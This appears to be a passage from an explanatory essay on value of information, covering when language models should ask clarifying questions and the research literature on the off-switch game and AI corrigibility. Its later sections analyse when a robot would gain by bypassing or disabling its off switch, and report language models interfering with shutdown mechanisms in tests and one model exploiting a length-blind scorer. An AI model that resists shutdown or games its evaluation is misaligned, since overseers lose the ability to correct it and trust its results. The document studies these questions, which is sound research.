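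Rules based on these ideas beat the standard bandit rule in Hay and colleagues' experiments, both on one-off choices and in Go. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) recounts how researchers later improved the search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, by similarly replacing the bandit rule for the immediate move with one designed for a single final choice. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) cites psychologists' proposals that people use the value of computation to plan and that animals replay the memories from which they have most to gain.

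Deciding how long to think also takes thought, so one could ask how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Even one level up, the problem is hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that simple versions of it are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The usual response is to end the regress with a rule that takes little computation, and to check whether the rule saves more computation than it uses. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that some reasoning about computation can work better than either none or an attempt to do it perfectly. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, had already studied how to divide a fixed amount of time between planning the computation and doing it.

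Callaway and colleagues' program learns its rule in advance, so it has little left to work out when a decision comes up. It performed nearly optimally on three kinds of problem, and in a simulated emergency it still did better after they counted the time spent on choosing computations. Learning the rule in advance is a good practical answer to the regress, though these results don't show that the rule is the best possible.

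### When a language model should ask

A language model asked to "book a flight to London" can't learn the traveler's budget by thinking longer. It has to guess or ask, and questions take up the user's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model make this choice with Howard's formula. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For a few candidate questions, it then predicts the possible answers and estimates how each would change those probabilities. The program uses the myopic rule, with a fixed penalty per question, to decide whether to ask or act.

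Dong and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four settings. Two were guessing games, in which the model had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations for a reward of 10. In the other two, it had to predict which of three flights a traveler would prefer, or shop online from a request with details removed. The researchers compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

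The scores below are for Gemini on the two guessing games. They combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. For each cost, the researchers tried nine settings of the alternatives and kept the best, an advantage their own method did not have.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score with value of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
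| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The method did well when the penalty for each question was low, but badly when it was high. A separate set of results for the same model and games gives 7.38 against 5.96 at a penalty of 0.01, so the exact margins are uncertain. With GPT-4.1, the method scored 0.35 on flights after about 1.5 questions, while the best policy of asking a fixed number of questions scored 0.32 after three or four. In the guessing games with the lowest penalty, it scored 14.14, slightly below the 14.40 for always asking the maximum number of questions.

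Two games show the effect of the stakes. In the animal game, the value-of-information program stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55 percent confidence, while the threshold rule asked seventeen questions to reach the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold rule stopped at 90 percent confidence with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information program asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

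### Probabilities supplied by the model

With accurate probabilities, a program that asks only when a question is worth its cost should do at least as well on average as one that asks nothing. At a cost of 0.20 it did worse, which suggests that Gemini overestimated how informative the answers would be. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities matched their success rates reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. The researchers also chose the rewards and the cost of a question, whereas an assistant in ordinary use would have to estimate how much a mistake or an interruption matters to its user.

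Overconfidence can be more harmful than asking too much. Suppose an assistant advising on the drug believes that 1 percent of patients are allergic, when the true figure is 10 percent. It calculates that the allergy question is worth 1. If asking reduces utility by 2, the assistant will recommend the drug without asking, for a true expected utility of −1, whereas asking first would have given 7. By underestimating the risk of an allergy, the assistant both overrates the drug and undervalues the question that would reveal the danger.

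Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether calculating value in this way is better than measuring information gain. They built two assistants for ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. The assistants were identical except that one chose by value of information and the other by information gain. In these tests, value of information mostly saved the user effort. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, its best correctness score was 0.55 out of 1, against 0.54 for information gain. As the researchers relaxed the limits on message length, the information-gain assistant came to ask roughly nine questions without improving, while the other never averaged more than 5.6. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, information gain scored slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57, but needed 6.9 questions and corrections instead of 3.6.

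Longer reasoning did not make up for missing questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini under an ordinary prompt, it asked very few questions and its answers improved little and unevenly. They suggest that the model spent the extra computation on its answer instead of on whether to ask. For an ambiguous request, the value of that computation is limited, since it cannot reveal what the user meant. (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite found a way around the problem by listing the Santa of every version. Its long answers outscored all the methods that asked questions, because the scoring did not penalize length.)

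Training can also teach a model when to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) prompted a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose between asking and answering. They report that it asked for clarification on roughly 41 percent of clear financial questions but only 33 percent of ambiguous ones. They then trained it with rewards for asking when a question was ambiguous and for drawing out replies that made the correct answer more probable. Afterwards it asked for clarification on roughly 87 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26 percent of the clear ones. Their reward is close to value of information because it measures information gain only about the answer the model has to give.

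### Finding the facts that change a plan

Guessing games come with a short list of possibilities, but an agent that schedules drivers or nurses has to work out for itself which facts might be missing. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks. In each task, an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records, such as that one vehicle must return by 10:00. An optimization program checks whether each fact changes the best plan. Many of the facts that change it have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that leaves the plan unchanged.

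Asking about a fact is useful only if the answer could change the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so asking about it is worth nothing. The price of maltose does change the best blend. Tang and colleagues measure a fact's importance by how much even the safest plan could lose if the fact is unknown. Unlike Howard's expected value, this worst-case measure doesn't require a prior, but both are zero when the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be.

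When four models received every fact at the start, between 5 and 28 percent of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for facts, between 58 and 98 percent were. One model asked almost nothing. The other three learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins, so they favored the relevant facts only slightly. On 17 of the larger tasks, even that preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four at first plans, asked about 11 questions per task there and learned only 37 percent of the relevant facts.

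The agents would probably do somewhat better in an office than these results suggest. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher might well mention the vehicle. Three of the four models were also "Flash" versions, which developers usually build for speed and low cost. But the gap between first plans made with the facts and those made without them is too large for either point to explain easily.

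Real people also gave less helpful corrections than simulated users. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of the replies from 19 human participants left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of those from an ordinary simulated user. An agent that expects a full explanation with every rejection will therefore undervalue asking before it acts.

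## Why a machine might let itself be switched off

A machine that leaves its off switch working can gain information, much as a language model does when it interrupts a traveler to ask which flight she wants. A person's decision whether to press the switch is evidence about what she wants. Most arguments about machines and off switches, however, are that a machine has reason to resist being switched off. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

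*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. She knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot. The robot aims to maximise her utility but has only a prior over U. It can bypass the switch and act immediately, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and letting her either approve it or switch the robot off.

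| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would approve | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human approves the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, deference is therefore worth

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

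This is Howard's formula, with the human's decision as the observation. The theorem that free information cannot hurt implies that Δ is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this, and also that Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision reveals only the sign of U, but that is all the robot needs to choose between acting and stopping, so her decision is worth as much to the robot as learning U exactly.

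Suppose a robot gardener is about to cut down an old tree. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the owner being glad, for a utility of +4, and 0.2 to her being attached to the tree, for a utility of −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. If the robot defers to the owner, she stops it in the bad case, so the expected utility is 3.2, which is 2 more than acting at once. If the probability that she'd be glad were only 0.6, acting would have an expected utility of −1.6, and a robot that couldn't defer would do best to switch itself off, for a utility of 0. Deferring would yield 2.4, so a robot that could defer would do better to defer than to switch itself off.

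The argument requires the owner's decision to reflect U. In the first case, she presses the switch 20 percent of the time. If lightning disabled the robot equally often, regardless of U, waiting would yield 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, less than the 1.2 from acting at once. A robot that modelled its owner's decision as random in this way would have a reason to bypass the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

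Suppose now that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.8 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 10 × e = 3.2 − 5.2e

This exceeds 1.2 only if e is below about 0.38. If the robot becomes 99 percent sure that she wants the tree gone, acting yields 3.86 and deferring to an infallible owner yields 3.96. Deferring then gains at most 0.1, and the limit on e falls to about 0.025. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that this kind of calculation works for any prior and any pattern of mistakes. It needs only the probability that the action is good, the average gain and loss, and the probability of a mistake in each case.

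Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human whose mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. She approves an action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy her decisions are. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deference is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

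Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the human becomes more willing to approve as the action improves. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action with a positive mean or approving one with a negative mean. The formula follows from an identity for normal distributions, E[U π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, subtracting the value of acting at once, μ, leaves σ²E[π′] minus μ times the probability that she presses the switch. The second term is the value her interventions would lose on average if they were unrelated to U. The first is the gain from their being related to U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

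For an action with a mean of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Human | Δ when σ = 2 | Δ when σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational (β = 0) | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Noisy (β = 1) | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| Coin toss | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The noisy human approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth 3 about 95 percent of the time. The less certain robot should defer to her, while the more certain one should go ahead. Sometimes we'd want a robot to go ahead without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the child an off switch.

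Uncertainty makes a robot more willing to defer, but too much can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled customers with different preferences and a robot that receives a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. Average utility was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. The loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. For example, a robot gardener that ignores most of what it has seen will ask before doing anything, but it won't know which of twenty jobs to propose.

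### After the robot has learned

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the robot can reduce its uncertainty by studying people, which weakens its reason to defer. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. The gardener's incentive to defer has fallen from 2 to 0.1 by the time it is 99 percent sure. Once it knows U, deferring to a rational owner has no value, and deferring to one who might err has negative value. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute as one between Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Russell's group at Berkeley.

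The problem can arise before the robot has learned anything. Suppose the owner errs 5 percent of the time, so that deferring yields 2.94. If the robot could disable its switch, watch her until it knew how she felt about the tree, and then decide, it would get the full 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which the robot learns only from the human's decision at the switch.

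Defenders reply that a robot that has correctly learned what people want is no danger to them, and that switching it off would then be a mistake by people's own standards. According to a comment on a later essay about the game, learning leads to bad results if the robot's model is wrong about how human behavior relates to human values, or if its prior leaves out the true values. The 2022 essay gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. Such an AI might ask people about the color, but if it is certain that it should make paperclips, no answer about the color will make it stop.

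I think this reply is correct about the theory, but it makes the theory much less reassuring than it seemed, because people want an off switch mainly in case the robot's model is wrong.

### A wrong model of what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the human values. If its model is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if the human sometimes gives bad orders. For instance, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

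The results change when the robot's model is wrong. A robot whose model lacks something the human cares about obeys too little, and may do worse than one that always obeys. For example, a gardening robot with no concept of noise may overrule an owner who tells it to use a rake instead of a leaf blower, because the order looks like a mistake. A robot whose model has extra, irrelevant features obeys more, and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore favor richer models that err on the side of obedience. They also propose treating disobedience of a first order as a warning sign. A robot that adopts whichever preferences make the orders most likely should follow nearly every first order, so if it is inclined to disobey one, its model is probably missing something.

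Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot with a programming error that orders to stop can't correct. A plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54. The faulty robot then prefers the plan whether it is good or bad, so it learns nothing useful from an order to stop, and adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. One time in twenty, the robot causes a loss of 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the human can gain the rest of the time.

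If the robot must shut down on command whatever it believes, the human can ask for the safe alternative and stop any robot that ignores her, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the point at which she could stop it. A large reward for shutting down makes a sound robot shut down too. A reward that exactly matches what the robot expects to lose is fragile, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch would then lead the robot to avoid it. Carey would like shutdown to depend on one small, verified component, but leaves open how to keep the robot from working around it.

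Milli and colleagues disagree with Carey mainly over how far a robot can be trusted to detect its own errors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents this as a debate over whether the robot's behavior is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey does. In practice their positions are closer than that, because Milli and colleagues also want today's imperfect robots to lean towards obedience.

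### Questions that cost something

The original game has no penalty for interrupting the human. If interrupting the owner lowers the payoff by 0.5, the gardener should still ask about the tree when it is 80 percent sure, for a net gain of 1.5, but not when it is 99 percent sure. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. This robot would be safe but too annoying to be of practical use, so the best robot will sometimes act without asking. A robot that does so need not ignore an order to stop, and Freedman and Gleave's robot still values such an order as information.

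The game can also run for many rounds. Suppose the robot has two possible actions and 100 rounds, and the human responds to its first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, so it stays on and proposes the second. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "yes" and "off" solves this problem. If she chooses "off" when she could have chosen "wait", the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer.

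Longer plans are also harder for people to judge, which makes mistakes more likely and deference less valuable. If the human approves only small steps, they make fewer mistakes but have to answer more questions. Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that their robots, when they fail, tend to pause or propose something else and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. But this depends on the robot having a reasonable model, since Carey's faulty robot does carry out the rejected plan.

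### What the robot knows and the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each player private information. In its File Deletion Game, a human wants an assistant to run some code that deletes files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

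| Human's system | Payoff from legacy code | Payoff from modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves it. The expected payoff over both versions is 1. They can do better by having the assistant run legacy code at once and wait only when the code is modern. The human then knows the code is modern whenever the assistant waits, so she approves it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best that two rational players with the same goal can achieve here, and it requires the assistant to act without the human's approval half the time.

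The assistant could fix this by telling the human which type of code it has. The human could then make the right choice every time, for a payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But when it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can make it defer less.

Giving the human better information can also reduce deference. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely systems and two equally likely types of code:

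| Human's system | Payoff from type A | Payoff from type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, and she should approve only on version 2.0, for a payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always waiting yields 7/6. But the payoff rises to 4/3 if the assistant runs type A immediately and waits only with type B, which she stops only on version 1.0. Her extra information makes waiting a more useful signal, so the assistant should wait less often.

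Better information never lowers the expected payoff here if both players choose the best joint policy, which extends the non-negativity theorem to two players. It can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the assistant's waiting implies. In both examples the assistant defers less and the human's payoff rises, so how often an assistant defers is a poor measure of how well it serves her. The payoffs rise only because the assistant shares her goals.

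In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference and keeping the switch accessible goals in their own right, ranked so far above the assigned task that no gain on the task can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts shutdown in a single round of the partially observable game. Its deference doesn't depend on the value of the human's information, so it need not fade as the agent learns.

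### Oversight over many steps

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the problem to a long series of decisions. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees. Unlike the off-switch game, the model doesn't require the agent to be unsure what the human wants. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some step, that choice cannot leave the human worse off. The proof assumes that a single shared function captures what either player gains by changing behavior, and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

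The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiments. The guarantee is then true almost by definition, and the difficulty is in writing a reward that correctly identifies unsafe actions. In one experiment, an agent learned a route across a grid, and the researchers then placed lava on it. The simulated human could only pick safe moves at random. After training, the agent asked the human near the lava, acted alone elsewhere, and reached its goal without entering the lava.

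*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the move is hazardous. A hazardous move is worth −840 to her and a safe one is worth +430, so the average is +49 and she would let the robot proceed. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is about to give way. But asking her would reduce the payoff by 100, and if she treats the question as routine she will trust the robot anyway, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack falls.

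If the robot and its operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she can infer from the question that she should stop it. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot assigns a probability above about 0.12 to her wanting to stop a hazardous move. As in the original game, the robot learns from the operator's decision, but here the operator also learns from the robot's question. The example is somewhat artificial because the robot cannot drop the plan on its own, which it could do in the original game. Over repeated rounds, the operator may also learn from accidents or from questions that she at first ignores.

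These theorems all concern idealised agents that choose the best policy for a stated goal, and today's language models are not built that way. In tests during 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Training can make a model ask more selectively. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 percent of the risky steps and 3.9 percent of the safe ones. They had built the risks into the tasks and rewards, and no real person took part, so the experiment shows that a model can learn when to ask under a known reward. It did not test whether the model would accept a shutdown that conflicted with its task.
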